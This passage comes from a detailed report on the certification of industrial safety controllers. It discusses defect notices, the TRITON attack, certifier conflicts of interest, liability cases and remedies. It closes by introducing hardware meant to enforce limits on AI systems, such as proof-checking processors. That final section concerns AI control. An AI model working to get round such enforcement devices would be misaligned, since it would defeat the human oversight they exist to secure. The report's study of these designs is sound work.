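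Universal Robots warned in *Software error interferes with Emergency Stop's removal of power* (2025) that pressing the emergency stop might halt the robot without cutting its power. The safety system still monitored the arm and would have cut the power immediately if the arm had moved. The robot behaves similarly in a safeguard stop, when it holds still under power because a person has come near. Universal Robots said the error broke the emergency-stop rules in IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, but posed no risk of injury.

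The company found the error in its own tests, under unusual circumstances, and struggled to reproduce it. It had received no reports from the field, but this is weak evidence that the error never occurred there, because a motionless arm looks the same with or without power, so few users would have noticed.

The emergency stop error affected versions 5.22 and 5.23 of the robots' main software and versions 10.9 and 10.10 of a newer line, PolyScope X. Earlier versions did not have it, so an update probably introduced it. Universal Robots says the TÜV Rheinland certification covers both lines but does not list versions, so it is unclear whether TÜV Rheinland examined these releases. An assessor who tested the emergency stop on an earlier version would have seen it work correctly. Whether TÜV Rheinland should have caught the error depends on what it agreed to check when the software changed.

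Two other notices from Universal Robots involve overlapping versions. *Safety Notice PROFIsafe* (2024) warns of a problem with robots that use the PROFIsafe safety network together with a three-position enabling switch, which an operator holds halfway down to allow movement. *Safety Notice* (2026) deals with commands received over a network.

| Date of notice | Affected versions of the main software | Problem | First corrected version |
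|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5.13 to 5.18 | Operator may think no program is running when one is | 5.18.1 |
| October 2025 | 5.22 to 5.23 | Motors may keep their power after an emergency stop | 5.24 |
| March 2026 | 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 | Robot may obey remote commands while someone controls it from close by | 5.25.1 |

In March 2026, Universal Robots announced a fault that was still present in versions 5.18.1 and 5.24, which customers had installed to correct a different fault. The company warned that it could cause serious injury or death, but only if the user opened network ports that are closed on delivery, the screen then wrongly showed them as closed, and an outside party connected and moved the robot while someone was within reach. The company again found the problem in internal tests and knew of no cases in the field.

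The certificate was less relevant to these two faults than to the emergency stop. The danger in the 2024 fault was that a person might misunderstand what the robot was doing. Universal Robots said the fault did not compromise any safety feature. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, to which TÜV Rheinland certified the robots, lists only four safety functions and has no cybersecurity requirements. The 2025 edition defines 15 and requires a safety-rated function that lets only one source control the robot at a time. Assessors working to the newer edition would have had to examine the kind of protection that failed in March 2026. Universal Robots expects its first certificates to that edition by January 2027.

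Universal Robots issued notices both before and after it changed certifiers in 2024. TÜV NORD's *Certificate* (2019) covered the safety system in four of its models from July 2019 to July 2024. In that period, Universal Robots (2021) warned that two software versions could cause unexpected motion if the customer had connected an external mode switch but no protective device.

### Version confusion

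The Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility in South Carolina, used a safety controller to monitor the air in one building for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The US Department of Energy's *Firmware Defect in Programmable Logic Controller* describes how the controller's processor unexpectedly went offline in July 2010. The system turned on the visual alarm in the process room, as designed for such a fault, but did not sound the audible alarm that would also have warned workers of tritium.

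The month before, the manufacturer, ICS Triplex, a subsidiary of Rockwell Automation, had issued a notice that model T8110 processors with firmware builds 115 to 127 were defective. Savannah River had build 115 on a model T8110B, which the notice did not mention, so the site took no action. After the failure, staff sent the manufacturer diagnostic data from the processor and learned that the notice applied to their model too. Build 128 corrected the defect.

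ICS Triplex sold the product range as TÜV-certified for SIL 3, but the Department of Energy does not mention a certificate or say whether build 115 was on an approved list. It also does not explain the defect, so it is unclear whether an assessor should have found it. The notice was incomplete even though the manufacturer knew which firmware was defective and needed only to list every model that used it. A certifier can check that a manufacturer has a procedure for such notices, but normally does not review each one before it goes out.

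The Department of Energy told its managers to make sure that staff interpret manufacturers' notices correctly, but staff at Savannah River had read the notice exactly as written. It is therefore worth asking the manufacturer about any closely related model, especially if the firmware number matches.

A later notice from Rockwell Automation covered only 30 serial numbers of one module, from N14091016 to N14091045. Some of these modules had a red "R" beside the serial number because the company had repaired them under an earlier notice, but they still needed replacing. A technician who saw the mark might reasonably have assumed that the problem was solved.

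The NRC found a related gap when it inspected the Tricon's manufacturer in 2008. For nuclear customers, the company had tested revision B2 of the main processor's circuit board but was producing revision B5. It had analysed the differences, but its list of qualified equipment omitted the revision, so a firm building a system from the list needed the analysis to find out which board was acceptable. The revision lists described earlier prevent this kind of mistake only if they are complete and people check them.

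### The TRITON attack

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the computer that engineers used to program its Triconex safety controllers. From there they installed malicious software, later called TRITON, on the controllers. The software could have let them disable the plant's protection or shut the plant down. Some controllers detected an inconsistency between their processors and went to the safe state, which stopped the plant and led investigators to the attack. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

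The controllers' diagnostics helped the plant, but probably because the attackers had made a mistake. If all three processors had received the same malicious program, comparing them would have shown no difference.

The 2006 Tricon certificate did not address such an attack, because it covered no security standard. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats if deliberate interference is reasonably foreseeable, but it leaves the methods to other standards. Staff at the plant had also left the physical key switch on the controllers in the position that allowed programming, against the manufacturer's advice.

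The certified equipment nevertheless had security weaknesses. Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities* (2020) lists five in older Triconex products. Invensys found and corrected them before Schneider Electric bought the company, or the Triconex team corrected them soon after. The affected versions include TriStation 4.1 and the communication modules in Tricon 10.2.1 systems, so a plant with the combination approved in 2006 could have had all five. One was an old support account that could give unauthorised people access to a project file. Schneider Electric does not link any of the five to TRITON.

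The company released the corrections between August 2009 and January 2015 and told customers directly when new versions were available. The weaknesses entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities only in 2020, after an independent researcher had reported them again. Assessors looking for security weaknesses in 2006 might well have found the support account, but looking for them was not part of TÜV Rheinland's task.

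### Where control-system accidents begin

Defects in controllers seem to cause only a minority of accidents involving control systems. The best-known evidence comes from *Out of Control*, a guide by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, whose second edition appeared in 2003. HSE analysed 34 incidents and assigned each one to the stage at which its main cause arose:

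| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The design and implementation group would normally include both design errors by the manufacturer and mistakes by the engineers who designed the plant's own system. On this classification, a certifier that found every design error in every controller could have prevented at most five of the 34 incidents. The largest group, specification, includes mistakes that a product certificate does not cover, such as overlooking a hazard or choosing the wrong pressure limit.

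The boundary between the stages is not always clear. The TriStation error was a design error, but it took effect only when an engineer changed an application, so an investigator might have counted any resulting accident under changes after commissioning. Better tools could therefore prevent some of the incidents in that group too.

Only five of the 34 incidents were attributed to design and implementation, and with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 31 per cent. HSE used incidents it happened to know about, not a random sample. The analysis dates from the guide's first edition in 1995, three years before IEC 61508, and covers control systems in general. Certification may since have reduced the share of accidents that begin with a product defect, or more complicated software may have increased it. HSE's figures are good evidence that specification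 and later changes deserve attention, but they don't measure how often certified controllers fail.

### What the notices leave out

Readers cannot answer that question from manufacturers' notices either, because the notices rarely give the number of affected units. Invensys does not say how many plants used the affected versions of TriStation or how many found a corrupted list. Universal Robots has sold more than 100,000 robots but does not say how many ran version 5.22 or 5.23. A buyer should worry more if the emergency stop error affected one robot in 100 than if it affected one in 100,000, but the notice would read the same in both cases.

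Rules are stricter in the American nuclear industry, where suppliers must tell the regulator how many defective components they have supplied and where. In a 2013 report, Scientech, a supplier of electronic modules, listed 72 defective components for the Ginna nuclear plant. It also reported that it began evaluating the defect on 6 February and finished on 1 March. With such information from every supplier, researchers could at least calculate how many products in service had a known defect.

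Notices also do not show whether certified products are better than uncertified ones. A fair comparison would need similar products in similar service, and equally careful reporting from both groups. Manufacturers of certified products may find more faults because they test more, and publish more of them because they have a procedure for it. The long series of notices from Universal Robots might therefore reflect poor software, thorough testing or both.

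Companies also decide which faults to report and how serious they are. Rockwell Automation issues a "Product Safety Advisory" for a fault that may cause harm and a "Product Notice" for one that may cause commercial or customer satisfaction concerns. It issued a safety advisory for the reset coil problem and a product notice for the disappearing compiler warnings. The second choice is questionable, because the AADvance safety manual requires users to run the check that produces those warnings on safety programs. An engineer who read only the safety advisories would have missed the notice.

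The NRC's 2008 inspection of the Tricon's manufacturer gives a rare view of how a company decides whether it must report a problem to the regulator. The manufacturer had a flowchart and five criteria for the decision, but its procedure did not explain how to work out whether a problem could create a substantial safety hazard, and the flowchart wrongly classed every deviation as a defect. The inspectors found enough evidence in two of the company's three completed evaluations that the problem was not a reportable defect, but not in the third. The NRC issued a violation at severity level IV, a low grade.

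TÜV Rheinland had visited the same site twice in 2006 and concluded that the company's development process met IEC 61508. The NRC inspectors were applying American rules on reporting defects, so their findings are compatible with TÜV Rheinland's. A manufacturer can satisfy a certifier about how it develops products and still be weak at judging the faults that emerge later.

Chance also affects which notices the public can read. The NRC's list of five Triconex notices and bulletins, all from 2011, is public because the regulator was reviewing a plan to install a Tricon at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. One notice describes a second TriStation error, in which merely connecting to a controller could corrupt an application. The Tricon is also common in refineries and chemical plants, but there is no comparable public file for those sites. The available cases therefore overrepresent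 products that nuclear sites use and companies that publish their notices.

### A billion hours without a failure on demand

Manufacturers can offer much more favourable evidence. Schneider Electric states that the Tricon has "logged more than one billion hours with no failure on demand". Ten thousand controllers would reach that total in just over eleven years, which is plausible for a product on sale since the 1980s.

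Hours are the wrong measure for this claim. A failure on demand can happen only when the plant needs the controller to act, and Schneider Electric does not say how often that was. If there were no failures in n demands, the probability of failure is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The result depends heavily on the assumed time between demands:

| Average time between demands | Demands in a billion hours | Highest probability of failure at 95% confidence |
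|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 114,000 | 0.000026 |
| 10 years | 11,400 | 0.00026 |
| 100 years | 1,140 | 0.0026 |

In the earlier example of a function that reached only SIL 1, the safety PLC had a PFDavg of 0.0001. The Tricon's record would comfortably support a figure like that if demands came once a year. If they came once every ten years, the record would still be impressive but would not support the figure.

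The limits in the table's last column are also too low if Schneider Electric didn't hear about every failure. If customers reported only half the failures, the limits would double. Customers have a reason to report a serious accident, but a plant with two independent layers of protection may recover from a controller failure without anyone telling the manufacturer.

The claim also depends on what the company counts as a failure. The company can leave out dangerous faults that technicians find in proof tests and faults that shut down a healthy plant, because neither kind occurs on demand. If a controller failed to act because TriStation had dropped a program from its list, the company might attribute the failure to the controller, the tool or the engineer who made the change. The claim could therefore be true despite all the Triconex defects described above.

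The hours must also have come from many versions of the hardware and software, and a defect can be specific to one version, as one of the TriStation errors was to version 4.6. The claim would be far more useful if Schneider Electric published the number of demands, its definition of a failure and the hours for each version.

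## Who pays the certifier and who can hold it liable

A manufacturer chooses its certifier, pays for the assessment and can take its next product to a different certifier. The plant owners and workers who depend on the assessment have no contract with the certifier and seldom see its report. The 61508 Association accepts that certification is a commercial relationship and asks certifiers to balance commercial interests against safety. It also concedes that functional safety certification "does not have the best reputation".

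### Why leniency could pay

According to Process Engineering, far too many companies demand SIL certificates in their purchase enquiries without asking for the safety manuals or reports that contain the data. To a manufacturer bidding for such an order, a lenient assessor's certificate is worth as much as a strict one's. If one certifier wants six more months of work on the software and another does not, the manufacturer saves money and starts selling sooner by choosing the second.

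The certifier also has a financial reason to keep the customer, because a manufacturer that returns with new products and pays for surveillance brings in far more than one assessment fee. Certifiers publish the certificates they issue, but normally not the applications they refuse or that manufacturers withdraw. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the manufacturer tried other certifiers before the one that issued its certificate.

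Lax certification can go unnoticed for years. Suppose 10,000 controllers are in service, each plant needs its controller to act once in ten years, and the controllers fail on 0.1 per cent of these occasions instead of the 0.01 per cent their manufacturer claims. On average, one controller a year then fails to act, instead of one every ten years. A second layer of protection may prevent an accident, and if it does not, investigators may blame the plant's maintenance. Plant owners would have to pool their records to notice the difference.

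Concern for reputation gives certifiers a reason to be strict, because a certifier whose certificates buyers distrust has little to sell. Some buyers can judge certificates for themselves. An engineer at an operating company noticed the tenfold difference between exida's failure rates and TÜV Italia's, and nuclear operators often commission their own assessments. Buyers also usually demand accreditation, which sets a minimum standard. exida's advisory council of end users pressed the company to assess how easily people could misuse a product by accident, which many other certification programmes leave out. Strictness can also be a selling point, and exida advertises that it refuses to accept warranty returns as the only evidence for a failure rate.

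These pressures are probably strongest for a safety PLC that a large oil company buys after months of study. They are weaker for a small valve that a distributor sells to a firm with no functional safety specialist.

### Impartiality rules and firms with several services

Under ISO/IEC 17065, accredited certifiers must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise their work. A certifier has to look continually for threats to its impartiality, including those from its owners, contracts and staff, and show how it removes or reduces them. It also needs a mechanism, usually a committee, through which interested parties such as manufacturers and users can examine its conduct, with no single interest in control. If top management ignores the committee's advice, the committee may act independently, for example by informing the accreditation body.

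The rules on consulting are more specific:

- No part of the certifier's legal entity may design, make, install or maintain the products it certifies, or offer consultancy to its certification clients.
- A separate company in the same group may do such work, but the certifier's managers, and the people who review assessments and decide on certificates, must stay out of it.
- The certifier may not suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper for customers of a particular consultancy.
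- Anyone who has consulted on a product must wait before reviewing it or deciding on its certificate. The usual period is two years.

The standard defines consultancy as taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product. An assessor may therefore explain a requirement or a finding but may not redesign the circuit. A general training course or a software licence normally does not count as consultancy.

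Several firms rely on that distinction. TÜV Rheinland certifies products and also trains and examines functional safety engineers. exida also sells courses and consulting. exida bars individual consultants from assessing their own projects, but ISO/IEC 17065 also restricts the company. A manufacturer that has bought advice from a certifier's group should therefore find out which legal entity gave it.

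Risknowlogy offers an even wider range. It runs courses and certifies people, products, complete safety systems, operating sites, management systems and the software that engineers use to calculate SILs. It describes this work as "inline with" ISO/IEC 17065 and two related standards but names no accreditation body. An unaccredited certifier may well keep its services apart, but no accreditation body checks that it does. Even if every employee is honest, a firm that trains the engineer and certifies both the valve and the calculation software can repeat the same mistaken assumption in all three without anyone questioning it.

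Under these rules, the client still pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the equivalent standard for certifiers of management systems, describes this payment as a potential threat to impartiality. Both standards rely on certifiers to manage the threat and on accreditation bodies to check them. The 61508 Association sensibly suggests that manufacturers ask a certifier how it avoids undue influence during an assessment, although the manufacturer is also the party most likely to exert that influence.

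### Direct evidence on functional safety

Nobody appears to have published direct evidence that IEC 61508 certifiers try to keep customers by passing products they should fail. To obtain it, researchers would need independent second assessments of a random sample of certified products, or internal records showing that certifiers treat valuable customers more leniently.

The closest evidence is the 400-fold difference between two failure rates for one solenoid valve and the weaknesses that Adelard found in certified systems, but both may reflect mistaken methods applied honestly. A researcher could count how many certified devices have a safe failure fraction just above 60 or 90 per cent, the boundaries that allow a higher SIL. An unusually large number would be suspicious, though manufacturers may also legitimately improve a design only until it reaches the boundary.

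### The Gujarat experiment

The evidence on pollution audits is much better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories and kept the rest as a control group.

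| | Ordinary audits | Changed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Independent repeat measurements | None the auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No | In the second year |

The ordinary system's rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed formal qualifications and a new licence every two years. They could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, far less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the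 measurements.

Repeat measurements in the control group showed that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the changed system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent.

The same auditors often behaved differently in the two groups. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both. Duflo and colleagues found that the improvement remained when they compared each firm's work across the two groups, so it did not come simply from picking more honest firms. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

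The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every treated factory received all of the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. With a higher fee alone, factories could still pay for a favourable report, and with repeat measurements alone, auditors would still compete for customers who valued leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work.

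In functional safety too, qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough if the customer chooses and pays the auditor. The 29 per cent figure, however, does not carry over. The factories wanted the cheapest report that would satisfy a legal requirement, and the regulator barely read it, whereas buyers of safety controllers ask for certificates voluntarily and some of them check. A pollution reading is also easy to repeat ten days later, while an assessment of a controller rests on many judgements about which two honest engineers may disagree.

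### Competition among emission testers

Competition between certifiers should lower prices and shorten delays, but it may also make certifiers more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined this possibility using data from 28 million vehicle emission tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price, so stations could not compete by charging less.

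Failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return the following year. Most stations also repaired cars, and a customer's repair business was worth much more than the test fee. Each additional station within 0.2 miles (about 320 metres) raised the chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the statistical adjustments. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra competitor led stations to pass at least one in 100 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

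Pass rates might be higher in busy neighbourhoods because the cars are newer or the mechanics more skilled, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. Those stations had no customers to lose, and having more stations nearby did not raise their pass rates. At ordinary stations, nearby competitors had a larger effect on pass rates for the model years whose test results were easier to manipulate. New stations, which needed customers most, were more lenient than established ones.

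Testers may also adjust their results when the limit changes. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emission limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Like these stations, functional safety certifiers get future work from satisfied customers. But each extra station had a small effect, and thousands of little-known stations competed at a fixed price. Only a handful of well-known firms certify most safety controllers, and they can compete on price, speed and reputation as well as strictness. The study is a good reason to doubt that more competition automatically improves certification, but it does not estimate how lenient the TÜVs or exida are.

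### The Grenfell Tower certificates

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The building's exterior panels had a polyethylene core, which burned fiercely. Their manufacturer, Arconic, held a certificate for them from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that assesses construction products and charges manufacturers for the work.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that Arconic had deliberately concealed how badly the panels performed in fire when fabricators folded them into the box shape used on the tower. The Inquiry also blamed the BBA, which it called incompetent and too willing to accommodate customers. It found that the BBA had not kept to its own system of checks or insisted on the contract terms meant to maintain standards, and had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and investigating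 their products rigorously.

The Inquiry also criticised UKAS, which had accredited the BBA. It found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour, that UKAS did not always pursue the failings it discovered, and that it relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed.

This case is closer to functional safety certification than the Indian audits are, because an accredited body assessed a technical product for its manufacturer and issued a certificate that designers relied on. The Inquiry had access to internal documents and witnesses that researchers rarely get. But it examined a disaster, not a random sample of certificates, and it found dishonesty by a manufacturer and incompetence at the certifier as well as commercial pressure. A certifier with no financial interest might still have missed the test results that Arconic was hiding. The findings show that accreditation can fail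 to stop this kind of conflict of interest, but not how often it fails.

### Contracts, disclaimers and negligence

The threat of paying damages for careless work could partly offset a certifier's temptation to please its customer. How strong that threat is depends on who brings the claim. Suppose a firmware error in a certified controller leaves the gas vessel's inlet valve open, the vessel bursts, and the explosion injures a worker.

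The manufacturer can claim against the certifier for breach of contract, but certifiers limit this liability in their terms. TÜV Rheinland's general terms of business, for example, have capped it at three times the fee for a fixed-price contract and at 2.5 million euros overall. The cap does not apply to intentional or grossly negligent breaches or to injury to people, for which German law makes liability hard to exclude anyway. If the fixed fee were 100,000 euros, the manufacturer could recover at most 300,000 euros for ordinary negligence, much less than the cost of recalling thousands of controllers. Manufacturers may also struggle to blame the certifier for their own engineers' errors.

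A certificate's limited scope narrows liability further, and exida's FMEDA reports include a standard clause disclaiming all liability for the use of the failure rates.

The plant's owner and the worker are not parties to the contract, so its cap does not normally bind them, but they must show that the certifier owed them a duty of care and that its negligence caused their loss. Courts have been more willing to find such a duty towards injured people than towards businesses that lost money or property. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo on a ship that sank about a week after the society's surveyor let it sail with temporary repairs. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft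 as airworthy owed a duty to a passenger injured in it.

An American case comes closer to product certification. In *Hempstead v General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss a claim that Underwriters' Laboratories, now part of UL Solutions, had negligently approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.

The injured worker would therefore have a better chance than an owner claiming for lost production. The worker would still have difficulty proving causation, which would require showing that a careful assessor would have found the error and that the manufacturer would then have corrected it. Some errors, like the TriStation defect, appear only after an unlikely sequence of steps. No published judgment appears to have held a certifier liable for an IEC 61508 certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to have insurance or reserves for such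 claims, so an injured person who won might be able to collect the award.

### PIP breast implants

TÜV Rheinland's longest legal dispute concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP secretly filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and many of the women who had received its implants sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, which had assessed PIP's quality system as its notified body under EU law. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

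A German woman, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros, arguing that its auditors would have noticed the fraud if they had examined delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15), the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices, examine business records or visit unannounced. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The Court added that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

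The national courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the established facts did not show that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In February 2020 the same court revived a claim by a health insurer. It held that the rules for notified bodies protect patients, so a breach can lead to damages, and told the appeal court in Nuremberg to re-examine the facts.

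In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that reversal in 2018. In May 2021, more than a decade after the fraud was discovered, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and the dispute moved on to compensation for individual women.

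Claimants have a weaker legal basis for holding a certifier liable over a voluntary IEC 61508 certificate. The German ruling of 2020 depended on legislation that gave notified bodies a role in protecting patients, whereas a manufacturer orders an IEC 61508 certificate to satisfy its customers. The ruling's reasoning could apply more directly when a notified body examines a safety component under EU machinery law. In either case, the Court's test would oblige a certifier to investigate if it saw warning signs, but a certifier that never asks for failure records is less likely to see them.

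### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a mining-waste dam operated by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had certified the dam as stable in September 2018.

ECCHR, a human rights organisation, supports a criminal complaint in the case. Its *Factsheet* (2026) reports that several other firms had refused to certify the dam because of safety defects. Internal emails suggest that staff at the subsidiary feared losing Vale's business if they also refused. According to Brazilian criminal investigators, the subsidiary then lowered its measurement standards so that the dam reached the required safety factor. These are allegations, and Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021) reports that TÜV SÜD said it was convinced it had no legal responsibility.

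Vale's search for a willing certifier is the clearest example in this field of something that manufacturers of safety controllers could also do. But the Brazilian engineers were judging one ageing structure for one powerful customer, and the certificate allowed the mine to keep operating, whereas a controller's certifier deals with many manufacturers and has a published standard to follow. It would be unfair to judge TÜV SÜD's functional safety assessors by a dam inspection in another subsidiary. Claims Journal (2021) reports that the group no longer offers dam safety inspections.

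In 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes and five of its workers with homicide. Disputes over which court had jurisdiction delayed the trial for years. Hearings started in February 2026 and are scheduled to run until May 2027.

About 1,500 people and public bodies are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly 600 million euros over the Brumadinho dam collapse. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), from one of the claimants' law firms, puts the claim for each close relative of a victim at about 680,000 euros. The court applies German procedure but Brazilian liability law, which a court-appointed expert explained to the judges in May. The claimants argue that if the engineers had refused the certificate, Vale would have had to restrict operations, warn the public and evacuate people.

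The court scheduled further hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. Nascimento (2026) reports in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the engineers who attested to the dam's stability were due to testify. A central question is what a TÜV SÜD engineer knew about the dam, according to Abendzeitung's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the company is liable.

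Munich prosecutors have also been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They had brought no charges by 1 December 2026, and ECCHR warns that the limitation period ends in January 2029. A certifier can therefore face a very large claim, but so late that the threat may have little influence on an assessor working to a deadline.

### The new Product Liability Directive

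Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes it easier for injured people to claim against manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent.

The Directive does not list certifiers among the businesses it makes liable. The list covers manufacturers of products and components, importers, authorised representatives, some storage and delivery firms and, in certain cases, distributors and online platforms. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on the product. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), a case under the old directive, the EU Court of Justice held that a trademark on a coffee machine could be enough, even if the trademark's owner did not otherwise claim to have made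 the machine. A claimant might try the same argument with a TÜV mark, but it would probably fail because a test mark identifies the product's tester rather than its manufacturer.

A claim against the manufacturer may still lead to claims against the certifier. Once the injured worker has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the assessment report. The report might show that the manufacturer ignored warnings or that the certifier skipped tests. The worker could then sue the certifier for negligence under national law, which the Directive leaves in place. A manufacturer that has paid damages might also seek a contribution from the certifier, subject to the cap in their contract.

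The plant's owner gains much less from the Directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. It therefore does not cover a destroyed vessel or lost production.

### Remedies and their costs

The arrangements tested in Gujarat could in principle work for safety controllers. Under random assignment, a manufacturer would apply to a central office, which would draw a certifier from those qualified for the product. Certifiers would no longer win business by being known as lenient. But manufacturers could not choose an assessor who already knows their technology, and certifiers sure of their share of the work would have less reason to work quickly or charge low fees. A weak certifier would receive as many products as a good one unless the office measured quality and excluded poor performers.

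Pooled fees would break the financial link between manufacturers and certifiers. Manufacturers would pay into a fund, which would pay certifiers a set amount for each type of product. Certifiers would cut corners if the amounts were too low, as the Gujarat auditors did, and manufacturers would pay for unnecessary work if they were too high. Setting fair amounts would be hard because controllers vary more than textile factories do.

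Both remedies need an organisation with the power to impose them. Gujarat's regulator had that power and adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. IEC 61508 certification is voluntary, so a manufacturer could hire a certifier outside the scheme unless its customers refused to accept that certifier's certificates. A group of large plant operators could refuse them, but it would have to agree on the rules and bear some of the cost.

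The Grenfell Tower Inquiry made a more radical proposal for construction products, that a public regulator should assess them and issue the certificates. In its February 2025 response, the British government declined to give the new regulator this task, arguing that a regulator that also certified products would have its own conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a controller might hesitate to announce that the controller was dangerous.

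Back-checks would fit into the existing market more easily. A second assessor would re-examine a random sample of certified products, perhaps by recalculating part of the FMEDA and repeating some fault-insertion tests. If a back-check cost a quarter as much as the original assessment and covered one product in five, it would add 5 per cent to the average cost. The second assessor would need access to confidential designs, and a different result would not prove that the first was lenient, since competent assessors can disagree. A fairer test would give several certifiers the same design file with known errors and count how many each found.

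When a product contains a component that another certifier has approved, such as a compiler, the new assessor already has to decide how far to trust the earlier work. The 61508 Association says this typically involves at least sampling the requirements. If certifiers shared the results of these checks with accreditation bodies, the bodies could see whose certificates repeatedly needed correction. But certifiers might be reluctant to report one another, and their confidentiality agreements might not allow it.

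Unannounced audits would address a different weakness, which is that manufacturers can prepare for scheduled ones. After the PIP scandal, the EU required notified bodies for medical devices to make at least one unannounced audit every five years. Similar audits of safety controller manufacturers would help show whether a factory builds the controllers as its documents describe. They would help less with software, because errors already in the code are the same whether or not the audit is announced.

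Published reports are probably the cheapest remedy. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that certificates from the proposed regulator include all the supporting test results and that manufacturers disclose a product's full testing history. A functional safety report could similarly list the sources of the failure rates, the faults inserted during testing, the requirements the product did not fully meet and the reasons the assessor accepted it anyway. Manufacturers would reveal a little more to competitors, and certifiers might write more cautiously if they knew that claimants' lawyers would read the reports. exida already publishes summary reports, which shows that some manufacturers will accept disclosure, and a large buyer could make such a report a condition of its next order.

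## Who could certify devices that enforce limits on AI

An AI enforcement device is hardware that would hold an AI system, or the chips it runs on, to stated limits. It might block unauthorised programs or stop a chip after a permitted amount of computation. Like a safety PLC, it would monitor a more complicated machine and switch that machine off if it crossed a limit. Nobody sells a complete device of this kind yet, but researchers have published several designs, most of which would need someone other than the manufacturer to confirm that they work.

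### Proof checkers and guarantee processors

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe. A person or an AI writes both. The hardware checks the proof against a written specification and does not run the program if the check fails. Tegmark and Omohundro call secure hardware that controls an action in this way a "provable contract", and would also use it in drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and they mention a proof checker with only 300 lines of code.

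Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts: a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both.

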